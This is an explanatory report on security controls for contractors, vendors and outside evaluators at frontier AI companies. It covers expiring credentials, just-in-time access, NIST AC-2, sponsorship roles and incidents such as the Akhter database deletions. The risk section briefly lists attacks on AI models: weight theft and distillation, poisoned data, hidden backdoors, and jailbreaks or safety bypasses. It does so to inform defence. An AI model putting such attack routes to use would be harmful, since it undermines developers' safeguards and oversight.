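# Time-limited and sponsored access for contractors and vendors at frontier AI companies

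## Which outsiders work on frontier models, and what they can reach

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They all rely on outsiders for some of their work. Outside firms write and grade training data, contract engineers maintain software, cloud operators run the machines, and independent organisations test the models. Each needs access to systems that hold trade secrets or that run a model with its safeguards switched off. Companies can control this access in three fairly ordinary ways. They can set an expiry date, require a named employee, the sponsor, to request the access and answer for it, and issue an account that reaches only what a defined task needs. How much these controls help depends on what the outsider can access.

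### Weights, pipelines and test systems

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts through training to get the outputs it wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and the developer has no reliable way to recall the copy. Most users instead reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their text to the developer's servers and returns an answer without giving them the weights.

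Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. People first produce the examples. A doctor might write a question and a good answer, or a worker might read two answers and mark the better one. A training job then runs on a cluster of specialised chips and adjusts the model's weights to fit the examples. At intervals the job saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights at that moment. Staff test the checkpoints, choose one and release it. Access to the training data matters because bad examples can alter the released model's behaviour. Access to checkpoints also matters, because a full checkpoint is a complete model, so permission to copy "only an intermediate checkpoint" is permission to copy a model.

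Evaluation infrastructure consists of the test model, a harness (software that feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and scores the results), a sandbox and the logs. The Business Standard article *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual environment for running security tests or unsafe code. The test model can be more dangerous than the public one because testers want to know what it can do without safeguards; OpenAI (2026) confirms that some outside cybersecurity tests deliberately lower them. The logs are easy to overlook, but they can contain the full text of every prompt that worked against the safeguards.

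### The outsiders and what they need

Data-labelling firms probably bring in the most people. Mercor, for example, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A gig worker on such a project needs a task page and instructions, but the firm holds much more. Mercor confirmed a breach in April 2026, and The Next Web (2026) pointed out that, because the company works inside several developers' data pipelines, the thieves may have got details of how those developers select data, label it and plan their training. A vendor can therefore hold important information about how models are trained without having access to any weights.

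The access contract engineers need depends on their work. An engineer repairing a build script needs only one code repository. Tuning training jobs requires permission to start them on the company's cluster, and an engineer with that permission can be only one or two more away from access to the stored checkpoints.

Cloud and data-centre operators own or run the hardware that holds the model weights. Their technicians need to reach racks, networks, power and cooling, but don't need to read what the machines are computing. The operator employs these technicians and issues their badges and accounts, so an AI developer can't set the expiry dates itself. It has to write its requirements into the contract and check that the operator meets them.

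Red teams attack a model or the system around it to find where the safeguards fail. They mostly need query access to the model, sometimes with a filter off, and a safe channel for reporting what they find. Independent evaluators have a broader job, which OpenAI describes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version and to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). METR also had a setup guide for the harness, but the listed access did not include a copy of the weights.

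In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November; thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and The Indian Express, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reports two remedies under discussion: having staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at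 two labs at the same time.

Hardly any of these outsiders need their own copy of the weights. Graders need tasks, red teams need the model's answers, and even evaluators who study a model's internals can do so on the developer's machines. Most of the avoidable risk comes from accounts that can reach more than their users need.

### Identity, permission and three things to do with a model

Authentication establishes who someone is, usually with a password and a second factor such as a hardware key. Authorisation determines what that person may do, and an access grant records which actions one identity may take on which systems. A stolen password defeats authentication, while an over-broad grant is a failure of authorisation and can lead to harm even when everyone is who they claim to be. The two failures can also combine. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude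 Mythos*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes a worker at an Anthropic contractor who reportedly used legitimate access and some guesswork to reach the restricted model. Expiry dates and narrow scope don't verify a user's identity, but they limit what someone can do with a stolen password.

The phrase "access to the model" is too vague to specify what an outsider is being granted. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into the part of the model on offer, the group that gets it, and the style of access, such as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. Sampling, or querying the model, returns outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Inspecting can mean looking at activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer) or at the weights themselves, and anyone who can read all the weights can in principle copy them. Fine-tuning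 or otherwise modifying a model affects everyone who uses the changed version.

These boundaries are not strict, because people with query access can sometimes learn how a model is built. Some APIs return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each candidate for the next piece of text. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

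### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues published their paper in January 2026 to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. They surveyed public evaluation reports and earlier research, talked to experts, and sorted what they found into three levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to work, and includes everything in the level below.

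| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it, including checkpoints and versions without harmlessness training; see its chain of thought; switch input and output filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards and how well the filters perform, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
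| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune it on custom data; change how it samples text; see log-probabilities and filter responses | Tool configurations, inference settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | View and change activations and other internal signals; fine-tune it towards a custom objective; test the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, employees' access rules | More than 20 business days |

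The authors believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They admit the text can be read in other ways. The time evaluators got in practice fell some way short of the table. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. The authors also knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. The November agreements may be changing that, since Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four partners, plans to analyse model internals.

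Under AL3, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while an evaluator inspects activations through a special API or on the developer's premises. The paper argues that deeper access reveals capabilities that querying misses, and suggests that developers could already offer AL2.

### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

Charnock and colleagues describe what evaluators might get. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, ask what could go wrong once they have it. Their paper came out in May 2026 from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It distinguishes seven types of access: querying; reading internals; writing to internals; configuration, such as system prompts; training and evaluation data; the tools, networks and credentials around the model; and the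 computing infrastructure underneath. (The paper's executive summary counts six types, and its matrix, which splits the data row in two, has eight.) Against these the authors set seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training a replica on the answers to a great many queries.
- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the training process to build something similar.
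- Model manipulation: an adversary alters the model itself, through poisoned data, a hidden backdoor or tampering with its safety controls.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an adversary gets round the safeguards of a model that stays unchanged.
- Accidental exposure: somebody leaks sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an adversary obtains an outsider's login and uses it.
- Access persistence: access stays live after the authorised period ends, and an adversary exploits it.

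Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, appears as an outcome of the others.

The framework draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations, which together involved 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, though the paper does not specify how, and a disclaimer states that the views are not necessarily Google's. Because Google is also one of the developers whose access decisions the framework is meant to inform, there is reason to look for independent evidence before relying on any one rating, though not to reject the framework.

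The ratings are high where a type of access is a primary mechanism for the attack, medium where it meaningfully helps, and low where it contributes indirectly. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative" and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of the real incidents they cite happened outside evaluations. The matrix is therefore a decent checklist of threats, ordered by expert judgement, but its ratings can't be read as probabilities. The broad ordering is plausible, with write access rated the most dangerous type overall and querying and evaluation results the least. For access persistence, the high ratings go to write access, connected tools and computing infrastructure.

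RUSI borrows Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3 but moves some items. It lists the weights under AL3 and puts raw chain of thought at AL2 rather than AL1. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol therefore falls at different levels in the two tables. METR's staff at Anthropic, with employee-level access to internal systems but no view of the architecture, fit neither table well. The levels are useful shorthand in a negotiation, but a grant of access has to name the systems and actions it covers.

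Another limit is that the taskforce considered only third-party evaluators of closed models, not data vendors, contract engineers or cloud operators. Its risk categories seem to apply to them too, since a stolen login works much the same way whoever owned it, but its ratings fit them less well. For example, RUSI's entry on training data concerns an evaluator who can see the data, whereas a labelling firm supplies the data and can change a model that way without write access to the weights.

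### One contractor, from request to removal

Suppose a developer hires an engineer from an outside firm for six weeks to repair the software that loads examples into fine-tuning jobs. An employee on the data team acts as sponsor and files a request stating the reason, the systems needed and an end date. A second person, the approver, checks and authorises it. The engineer logs in with a hardware key and gets a scoped account, which can edit the loader's code and run small test jobs on made-up data but can't open the checkpoint store. If somebody steals that login in week three, the account's scope limits what the thief can reach. In week four the engineer needs the logs of a failed production job. The sponsor backs the request, and the approver allows four hours of just-in-time access, which ends automatically that evening. The account also expires automatically at the end of week six; if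 the repair is running late, the sponsor has to ask for more time and explain why. The expiry doesn't cover the laptop, the shared folders or an access key that the engineer created for the test jobs, which has no expiry date, so the sponsor has to deal with these during offboarding. If the sponsor changed teams in week five and nobody took over the duty, the key still works after the engineer's account has expired.

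## Access that expires

"Time-limited" can refer to at least five different end dates. A developer may set one and leave the others open, as happened with the loader engineer's key.

### Five clocks

| Clock | What stops when it runs out | What can stay live |
|---|---|---|
| Contract end | The outsider's right to do the work | Every account, key and permission |
| Account expiry | New logins under that identity | Sessions already open, and keys created earlier |
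| Permission expiry | Particular actions on a particular system | The account and its other permissions |
| Session timeout | One spell of being logged in | The account, so the user can log in again |
| Token or key lifetime | Use of that one credential | Other credentials, including any that can fetch a new token |

Hurel and colleagues list two separate controls for time-limited access. The developer and the evaluator agree on a clause that makes access time-bound, and the developer programs credentials to expire automatically. If a company has only the clause, a former contractor can still log in, though the company would then have grounds for complaint.

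Account expiry is stronger, though some systems check the account only at login. If a contractor opens a twelve-hour session at 6 p.m. on Friday and their account expires at midnight, they may be able to keep working until 6 a.m. on Saturday.

Tokens also complicate expiring access. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Under OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act inside another, a service often issues an access token that lasts perhaps an hour and a refresh token that lasts much longer. The application can exchange the refresh token for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Even if access tokens expire quickly, anyone who steals the refresh token can keep getting in until it expires or someone cancels it.

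A person's access to a system ends only when every route into it has closed, so a developer has to check them all. A route that requires both a working account and a working permission closes when the first of the two expires. Suppose an engineer's account lasts until day 42 and its permission to use a test cluster lasts until day 28. That route closes on day 28. But if the engineer also has a key that works independently of the account and never expires, the engineer's access to the cluster has no end date.

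### Just-in-time access, step by step

Just-in-time access puts a very short clock on the permission and leaves the account alone. The outsider keeps an ordinary login that can do little, and gets anything sensitive for one job at a time:

1. The outsider files a request that names the system, the action, the length of time and the reason, usually with the number of a work ticket.
2. An approver checks the request against the ticket and authorises it. For low-risk systems, software may apply a rule instead.
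3. The access system adds the permission to the account, or issues a fresh credential that works only for this job, with an end time attached.
4. The outsider does the work while the system logs it.
5. At the end time the system removes the permission, cancels any credential it issued and closes open sessions. If the work isn't finished, the outsider has to ask again.
6. Somebody reviews the log, at least for the most sensitive systems.

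The fifth step, removing the permission, is easy to get wrong because a system can do it and leave the session that uses the permission running. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), specifies that the removal should cover all the relevant systems. The report puts just-in-time access for administrators at the third of its five security levels, which a company would need against organised cybercriminals or its own insiders. It pairs this with "privilege bracketing", in which staff do routine work on low-privilege accounts and switch into a privileged mode only for a specific task, with a record of each switch. Extending these controls to contractors seems reasonable, as a contractor who repairs a production job may briefly need the same powers as an administrator.

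An outsider can still use a short access window to create something that outlasts it, such as a new key, a scheduled job or a copy of a file. The fifth step covers only what the access system issued, so the system should either block the creation of new credentials during a window or list them for removal.

### What NIST SP 800-53 requires

Many organisations take their rules for managing accounts from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to follow it. Private AI companies mostly use it by choice or because a customer requires it.

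Revision 5 of the catalogue covers accounts under a control called AC-2. According to G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, an organisation must assign account managers, specify who may use each account and with what privileges, and require approval before anyone creates one. Open Security Architecture notes a further requirement to align account management with the procedures for dismissing and transferring staff. Several numbered enhancements then deal with time:

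- AC-2(1) requires automated support for managing accounts. STIG Viewer's *Automated System Account Management* gives examples, including a notice to account managers when a user leaves or changes jobs.
- AC-2(2) requires software to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator", as G5 Cyber Security quotes it.
- AC-2(3) requires the organisation to disable accounts within a set period once they have expired, no longer belong to anyone, break policy or have sat unused for too long, according to G5 Cyber Security.
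- AC-2(13) requires the organisation to disable a person's accounts within a set period of discovering that the person poses a significant risk. G5 Cyber Security includes the explanatory note, which covers people who intend harm and people through whom an adversary will cause it.

NIST lets each organisation set its own time periods under AC-2. A company could allow itself 90 days to disable an expired account and still have a documented process. Anyone checking a vendor against AC-2 therefore needs to ask which periods the vendor chose.

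The inactivity rule also misses accounts that stay in use after their owner leaves. A nightly script that uses a departed engineer's account keeps it active, and so does anyone who has stolen the login. The rule is useful for finding forgotten accounts, but those are less worrying than accounts that somebody is still using.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* reproduces NIST's discussion, which lists temporary accounts, along with shared and guest accounts, among the riskier types that organisations may wish to prohibit. For contractors, a personal account with an end date is probably safer than a generic "temp" login that passes from one worker to the next.

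### Account-hours

An invented example gives a sense of how much exposure a short window removes. Suppose 40 contractors each need a sensitive system for two hours a week over 90 days. An account-hour is one hour during which one account can reach that system. With standing access, the total is

40 contractors × 90 days × 24 hours = 86,400 account-hours.

If each contractor instead gets one two-hour window a week for 13 weeks, the total is

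40 contractors × 13 windows × 2 hours = 1,040 account-hours.

That is about 83 times fewer. The scheme requires 40 × 13 = 520 requests. If each takes ten minutes of other people's time, which is a guess, they take about 87 working hours in total. Leaving access open only during a 40-hour working week would require no requests, but the total would be 20,800 account-hours, so exposure would fall only by a factor of about four.

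The factor of 83 applies to a thief who tries a stolen login once, at a random moment, and has roughly a 1.2% chance of finding the window open. A thief who tries every few minutes will get in when the next window opens, within about a week. A dishonest contractor can request a window. Just-in-time access protects less against these two, though it limits them to two hours at a time instead of three months, and the thief's failed attempts leave log entries that somebody might notice. The amount they can take in two hours depends on how fast they can copy and on any egress limit.

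### How long access outlives the work

Outside work often finishes early, or stops when a project changes direction. Suppose access lapses unless the sponsor renews it every *T* days, the sponsor renews only while the work continues, and nobody revokes anything by hand in between. Let the work end *u* days after the last renewal. The access then stays live for another *T* − *u* days. If the work is equally likely to end at any point between renewals, *u* averages *T*/2, and so does the time left over:

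average lingering time = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *u*) d*u* = *T*/2.

With renewal every 90 days, access lasts an average of 45 days after the work ends, and nearly 90 at worst. Monthly renewal reduces the average to 15 days, and weekly renewal reduces it to three and a half. The 40 contractors above would have 1,800 account-days of unneeded access over one 90-day cycle.

The formula is too pessimistic where the work ends on a date that everyone knew in advance, because the developer can set the expiry for that day. It is too optimistic about sponsors. Suppose a sponsor mistakenly renews finished work with probability *p* each time the question comes up. The expected number of mistaken renewals is *p*/(1 − *p*), and each adds *T* days, so the average becomes

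*T*/2 + *pT*/(1 − *p*).

With monthly renewal and a sponsor who wrongly approves half the time, access stays open for an average of 45 days after it is no longer needed, 15 until the next renewal and 30 more because of wrong approvals. A sponsor who never wrongly approves gets the same average with renewal every 90 days. Shorter intervals also mean more requests, which could make sponsors less careful, so the shortest interval isn't necessarily the best.

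### Which lingering access matters most

Hurel and colleagues give a different reason for each of their high ratings for access persistence. Someone who keeps write access can keep changing the model, a backdoor in a connected tool can let an attacker return, and access to computing infrastructure is the "hardest to detect and revoke". Querying and configuration get medium ratings. For instance, an evaluator whose API access never ends can keep collecting answers long after the test is over.

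The entry is "N/A" for reading a model's internals, including its weights, and also for training data and evaluation results. Hurel and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that someone who could read the weights could already have copied them, so it matters less whether the permission expires.

Even so, "N/A" looks too lenient. Developers keep producing new checkpoints and data, so an evaluator whose read access lingers for 45 days might be able to take the next model too. In the paper's summary, access persistence also amplifies threats "across every access type and level", which is hard to reconcile with three "N/A" entries. A medium rating would be easier to defend.

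The taskforce has little evidence on this category. Its one real example is a publicly accessible folder where a firm working for Anthropic had left guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning. The taskforce acknowledges that this was a misconfiguration and reports no sign that anyone misused the contents. Nobody's authorised period had run out, so the case provides little evidence about expiry.

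### The Akhter brothers: one account off, one still on

A case from outside AI is a better test. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company that hosted databases for US government agencies. According to the US Department of Justice, the company dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction.

According to a court document from the U.S. Department of Justice, the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m. It had also cut off his virtual private network, the encrypted connection he used to reach its systems. He tried to get in but failed. At about 4:55 Muneeb got into the network and told his brother that he was still connected. A minute later Muneeb blocked other users from changing a government database and then deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

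HHS-OIG's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025) reports that a grand jury indicted the brothers on 13 November 2025. A jury has since convicted Sohaib. The description of what Muneeb did comes from prosecutors, who have been inconsistent about the timing. The department's announcement of the verdict says the deletions took "several hours", while the court document places them within 56 minutes.

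On either version, an expiry date would have come far too late, because a company sets it for the planned end of the work and a dismissal usually comes sooner. Even with monthly renewal, Muneeb would have had about 15 days of access left on average. Just-in-time access would have stopped him if he had no window open when he was dismissed. But if he was partway through a two-hour window, he would have had an hour left on average (*T*/2), and by the court document's timing he needed less than that.

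The company failed to revoke Muneeb's access in time on the day of the dismissals. "Still connected" could mean that nobody had disabled his account, or that someone had but his session stayed open. The company needed to disable both accounts and end every open session before the meeting began. It had a chance to prepare because it already knew about the conviction that prompted the dismissals. NIST's enhancement for high-risk individuals is meant for this kind of situation, although a past conviction alone might not count as the reliable evidence of intent to harm that it requires.

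The databases were also on the contractor's servers. An AI developer whose data is stored in a vendor's systems is in a similar position to those agencies. It can disable the accounts it issued, but it depends on the vendor to revoke access for the vendor's own staff.

### Salesloft Drift: theft from a current supplier

Drift is a chatbot from Salesloft that businesses connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Hurel and colleagues recount that in August 2025 Google's threat-intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen the OAuth and refresh tokens Drift used for those connections. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of data from companies that used the chatbot, although nobody had left or been dismissed. Salesloft said the attackers were looking for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data platform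 Snowflake.

An offboarding checklist would not have led anyone to remove Drift, since it was an approved application with a current purpose. Shorter-lived tokens could have helped. A token stolen at a random point in its life stays valid for half that life on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour access token and 45 days for a 90-day refresh token. Cutting only the access token's life to one hour would therefore achieve very little if the thief has both.

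The credentials inside the stolen records make the problem worse, because each has its own expiry date or none. Cancelling Drift's tokens doesn't cancel an Amazon key that a customer had stored in those records, so the customer also has to find and replace that key. An AI developer could face the same problem if it uses long-lived tokens to connect a labelling tool or an evaluation harness to its storage. If the stored files contain other keys, an expiry date on the vendor's token limits only part of the exposure.

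### Copies and changes

Expiry prevents future use of a permission but doesn't undo earlier use. In its charges against Muneeb Akhter, for example, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that he stole copies of tax information on at least 450 people. Disabling someone's account does not delete copies they already have on their own equipment.

Theft can also happen entirely while access is still authorised. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of an employee at a large technology company who allegedly uploaded proprietary technical information and then left to start his own firm. Neither setting an expiry date nor revoking access on the last day will prevent theft by an employee who still has a valid reason to open the files.

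Some systems make the copy itself expire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for exports and working copies that become unreadable after a time limit, at the end of a project or when they lose contact with the company's network. This belongs to the fourth of their five levels, which is meant to defend against the routine operations of state-backed hackers. Expiry can work while the file stays encrypted and the company controls the key, but it doesn't affect a photograph of the screen or a plain-text copy that someone made while the file was open. The same level includes unique markers in each person's copy, which can help a company trace a leak.

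Changes made through an account also remain after it is disabled. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reported that some agencies permanently lost all the freedom-of-information requests they had received between 14 and 18 February. Disabling Muneeb's account at 5:53 would not have restored them. Recovery depends on backups that the departing person could not reach. For a fine-tuned model, it depends on earlier checkpoints and a record of what changed.

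### What people remember

Knowledge is even harder to recover. RAND's July 2026 report covers what it calls algorithmic insights, which are new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights are also short enough to pass on in a conversation. The report's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, a hugely important idea that could have leaked that way.

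The RAND team consulted 20 experts in a process centred on a workshop in May 2025. The experts judged that attackers at every level of ability could exploit former employees, even an amateur with a few days and a budget of $1,000. These are the opinions of a small panel, and the team doesn't present its list of threats as complete. But the threat is plausible without much evidence, because a former worker can answer a question at a new job without logging in to anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the worker may not even realise the answer is a trade secret.

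Automatic expiry can handle only a small part of the report's offboarding procedure for staff and contractors. The company closes every account, and an end date can do most or all of that. The company also withdraws physical access, recovers laptops and storage devices, gets confirmation that the person has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing duties under confidentiality agreements. The confirmation and the reminder depend on the person's honesty or on the threat of a lawsuit.

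Knowledge loses value over time. The paper calls the period in which an innovation gives an advantage its shelf life, which is only weeks for some innovations but may be years for others. A developer can't set that period in advance, since it depends on when competitors make the same discovery or find something better. The developer has more control over what outsiders learn. At the second of RAND's levels, companies already share sensitive research only with the people who need it for their work. A contractor on a six-week job to repair a data loader, for example, doesn't need to see the training methods that the data will support.

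## Sponsorship: an employee who answers for an outsider's access

The sponsor's job is to choose when an outsider's access ends, decide whether to extend it, and notice if the work finishes early. The company can ask the sponsor why the account exists and why it is still open, but the sponsor doesn't guarantee the outsider's honesty.

### The sponsor and four similar roles

Several other people deal with an outsider, and a company can easily assume that one of them is doing the sponsor's job.

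| Role | Usual employer | What the person does | What the person may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | Decides whether the outsider still needs access, to what, and until when | What the outsider does from hour to hour |
| Approver | Developer | Authorises or refuses one particular request | Whether the need will continue next month |
| Contract manager | Developer | Checks that the vendor meets its terms and gets paid | Which systems each worker uses |
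| Vendor's supervisor | Vendor | Directs the worker's daily tasks | What else the worker's account can reach |
| Escort | Developer or a contractor | Watches a visit or a session and can stop it | Why the work is necessary |

Suppose the engineer repairing the data loader finishes in week four of six. The sponsor is best placed to know that the engineer no longer needs access, because the sponsor asked for the repair and is now using the loader. The contract manager has no reason to act, because the agreement lasts a year and covers a dozen of the firm's engineers. The engineer's supervisor arranges a job with another customer and probably doesn't think about accounts that cost the firm nothing. The approver authorised four hours of access to some logs and has since dealt with fifty other requests.

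One person can hold two of these roles, which may be hard to avoid in a small team. Sponsor and approver are probably the worst combination, because the person who wants the work done would be the only check on how much access the outsider gets. Anthropic's two-party control over model weights follows the same reasoning.

### What a sponsor does, in order

1. State the need. "Help with fine-tuning" is too vague to justify any particular permission. "Repair the loader's handling of long examples" tells an approver which repository the engineer needs.
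2. Choose the scope and the end date, starting from the task and not from what the last contractor had.
3. Confirm identity and vetting. The sponsor doesn't carry out the background check, but confirms that somebody has, and that the person who starts work is the person who passed it.
4. Renew or refuse when the end date arrives.
5. Report changes, such as a new task, a replacement worker or a request that doesn't fit the job.
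6. Close the access, including any keys, devices and shared folders that an automatic expiry would miss.

When a sponsor forgets to renew a contractor's access, it matters whether that access ends or continues by default. Ending it will lock out a contractor who is still working, which is annoying but easy to find because the contractor will soon complain. Nobody complains about an unnecessary account, so if access continues by default, a busy sponsor can extend it by doing nothing. Ending access by default doesn't stop a sponsor from renewing carelessly, though.

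### Federal identity cards and laboratory hosts

US federal agencies use sponsors when they issue Personal Identity Verification (PIV) cards, which employees and contractors use to enter government buildings and log in to government systems. *The Sponsor Role*, a training page from the shared card-issuing service USAccess, requires the sponsor to be a government official in a position of responsibility whom the agency has authorised in writing, so a contractor's own boss can't be the sponsor. The sponsor confirms that the applicant needs a card, opens the applicant's record and manages the account.

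The sponsor shares the vetting of the applicant with others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Role Holders* page makes a separate official, the registrar, responsible for ensuring that background checks have taken place and for the final decision to issue the card. FIPS 201, the federal standard for the cards, also bars anyone from issuing one without the cooperation of another authorised person. The standard's chapter on identity checks, NIST's *Common Identification, Security, and Privacy Requirements*, requires applicants to appear in person at least once, at an issuing office or a supervised remote station, and to produce two identity documents. Applicants with no suitable investigation on file must also give a full set of fingerprints. If the process takes several visits, the issuer must confirm by biometric comparison that the same person came each time.

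This arrangement divides the work because the official who knows why a contractor is needed may not know whether the contractor's passport is genuine. AI developers could divide the work the same way without adopting the whole procedure, which would be slow and expensive for a two-week labelling job.

US national laboratories have a similar role for foreign visitors. The Department of Energy's order on access by foreign nationals calls this person the host and makes them responsible for the visit's day-to-day activities. A host works more closely with the outsider than a card sponsor needs to, and so has a better chance of noticing a request unrelated to the project. A colleague can escort the visitor through a restricted building in the host's place. Such close contact takes time, which limits how many people one researcher can host.

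### Sponsors for guest accounts

Ordinary companies are more likely to encounter sponsorship in their account software. Microsoft Entra ID, a widely used system for managing logins, lets a company create guest accounts for people from other organisations. Microsoft's *Sponsors field for B2B users* defines the sponsor as the person or group that manages and monitors the guest's account throughout its life and ensures the guest has appropriate access. Whoever sends the invitation becomes the sponsor unless they name someone else. Being a sponsor gives no administrative powers, but a company can choose sponsors to approve guests' access requests.

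These defaults make it easy to fill in the field without creating much responsibility. The person who sent the invitation may have been an assistant helping with a meeting. An account can have up to five sponsors, and any of them can be a group, so a guest might have eighty sponsors, none of whom expects to do the work. In late 2024, Microsoft listed as a known issue that guests invited through SharePoint, its file-sharing service, got no sponsor.

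Older guest accounts are more likely to lack a sponsor. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Guest Accounts Can Now Have Sponsors* (2023) notes that guest accounts arrived in the summer of 2016, about seven years before the sponsor field. Microsoft's *Assign sponsors to existing guests* acknowledges that many existing guests may have no sponsor, and tells administrators to audit the accounts and find suitable employees. Office 365 for IT Pros also reports that when sponsors first appeared, the audit log showed that someone had updated an account's sponsor information, but not what they had changed. An investigator using that log alone couldn't have worked out who was responsible for the account on a given date.

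Microsoft's original sponsor field gave a company a list of names but no regular reason for anyone on it to act. By 2026 Microsoft was adding duties for sponsors. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* page, part of a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview feature in which sponsors review their guests, extend or end the sponsorship, and take on eligible guests who have no sponsor. Daily.Entra.News' *Lifecycle Workflow Unsponsored Guest Removal* (2026) describes another preview feature, for cleaning up guest accounts without a valid sponsor.

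### When the sponsor leaves or changes team

Sponsorship adds a risk, because a contractor's account now depends on the sponsor staying in their job. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose a developer has 200 contractors who each work for a year, and each sponsor has a 15% chance of leaving or changing team in that time. About 200 × 0.15 = 30 contractors will lose their sponsor. If each contractor has two sponsors, who leave independently, about 200 × 0.15² = 4.5 will lose both. But departures are often connected, because a reorganisation can move a whole team at once. Two sponsors may also each assume that the other is checking. For a six-week job, the chance of losing a single sponsor is under 2%, so planning for a sponsor's replacement matters most in long vendor relationships.

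Standard procedures for staff transfers can miss sponsored access. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, a page from the US government's approval programme for cloud services, reproduces the relevant controls from NIST's catalogue. One of them, PS-5, requires an organisation to review whether an employee who moves to a new position still needs their current access, but it doesn't mention access the employee sponsors for others.

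For guests, Microsoft's documentation suggests that an administrator name a new sponsor as part of the old one's offboarding. AI agents can also have accounts and sponsors in Entra, and when an agent's sponsor leaves, the software can automatically pass the role to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is told about the transfer unless the company sets up notifications. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager doesn't know they are now responsible for it. Microsoft provides tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors.

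The same thing could happen with contractors, and a silent transfer may be worse than a blank sponsor field, because a search for accounts without sponsors will miss an account whose new sponsor doesn't know about it. A safer rule would require the new sponsor to accept each account and restate why it is needed, and would suspend access if nobody accepts within a few days. The departing sponsor's manager could act as sponsor in the meantime.

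Under Microsoft's rules for agents, sponsors can disable an agent's identity but can't enable it again, according to Daily.Entra.News. A similar rule is worth adopting for contractors. A sponsor could cut off a contractor's access without waiting for an administrator, but restoring it would take a second person. A careless or malicious sponsor could at worst use that power to interrupt some work.

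It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer sponsors its contractors in this way. None is well known for publicly describing such a scheme, though a company could run one without publishing it. Proposals for the industry don't cover it either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, including access to model versions with reduced safety filters, and summarize vetting and any security violations. The count would help a regulator see how far access has spread. Adding the number of contractors without a current sponsor would take little extra work and give some indication of whether anyone is managing their access.

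### The argument for a sponsor

The case for sponsorship depends on three claims:

1. The sponsor knows what the outsider needs.
2. The sponsor has a reason to check.
3. The sponsor notices when the need ends.

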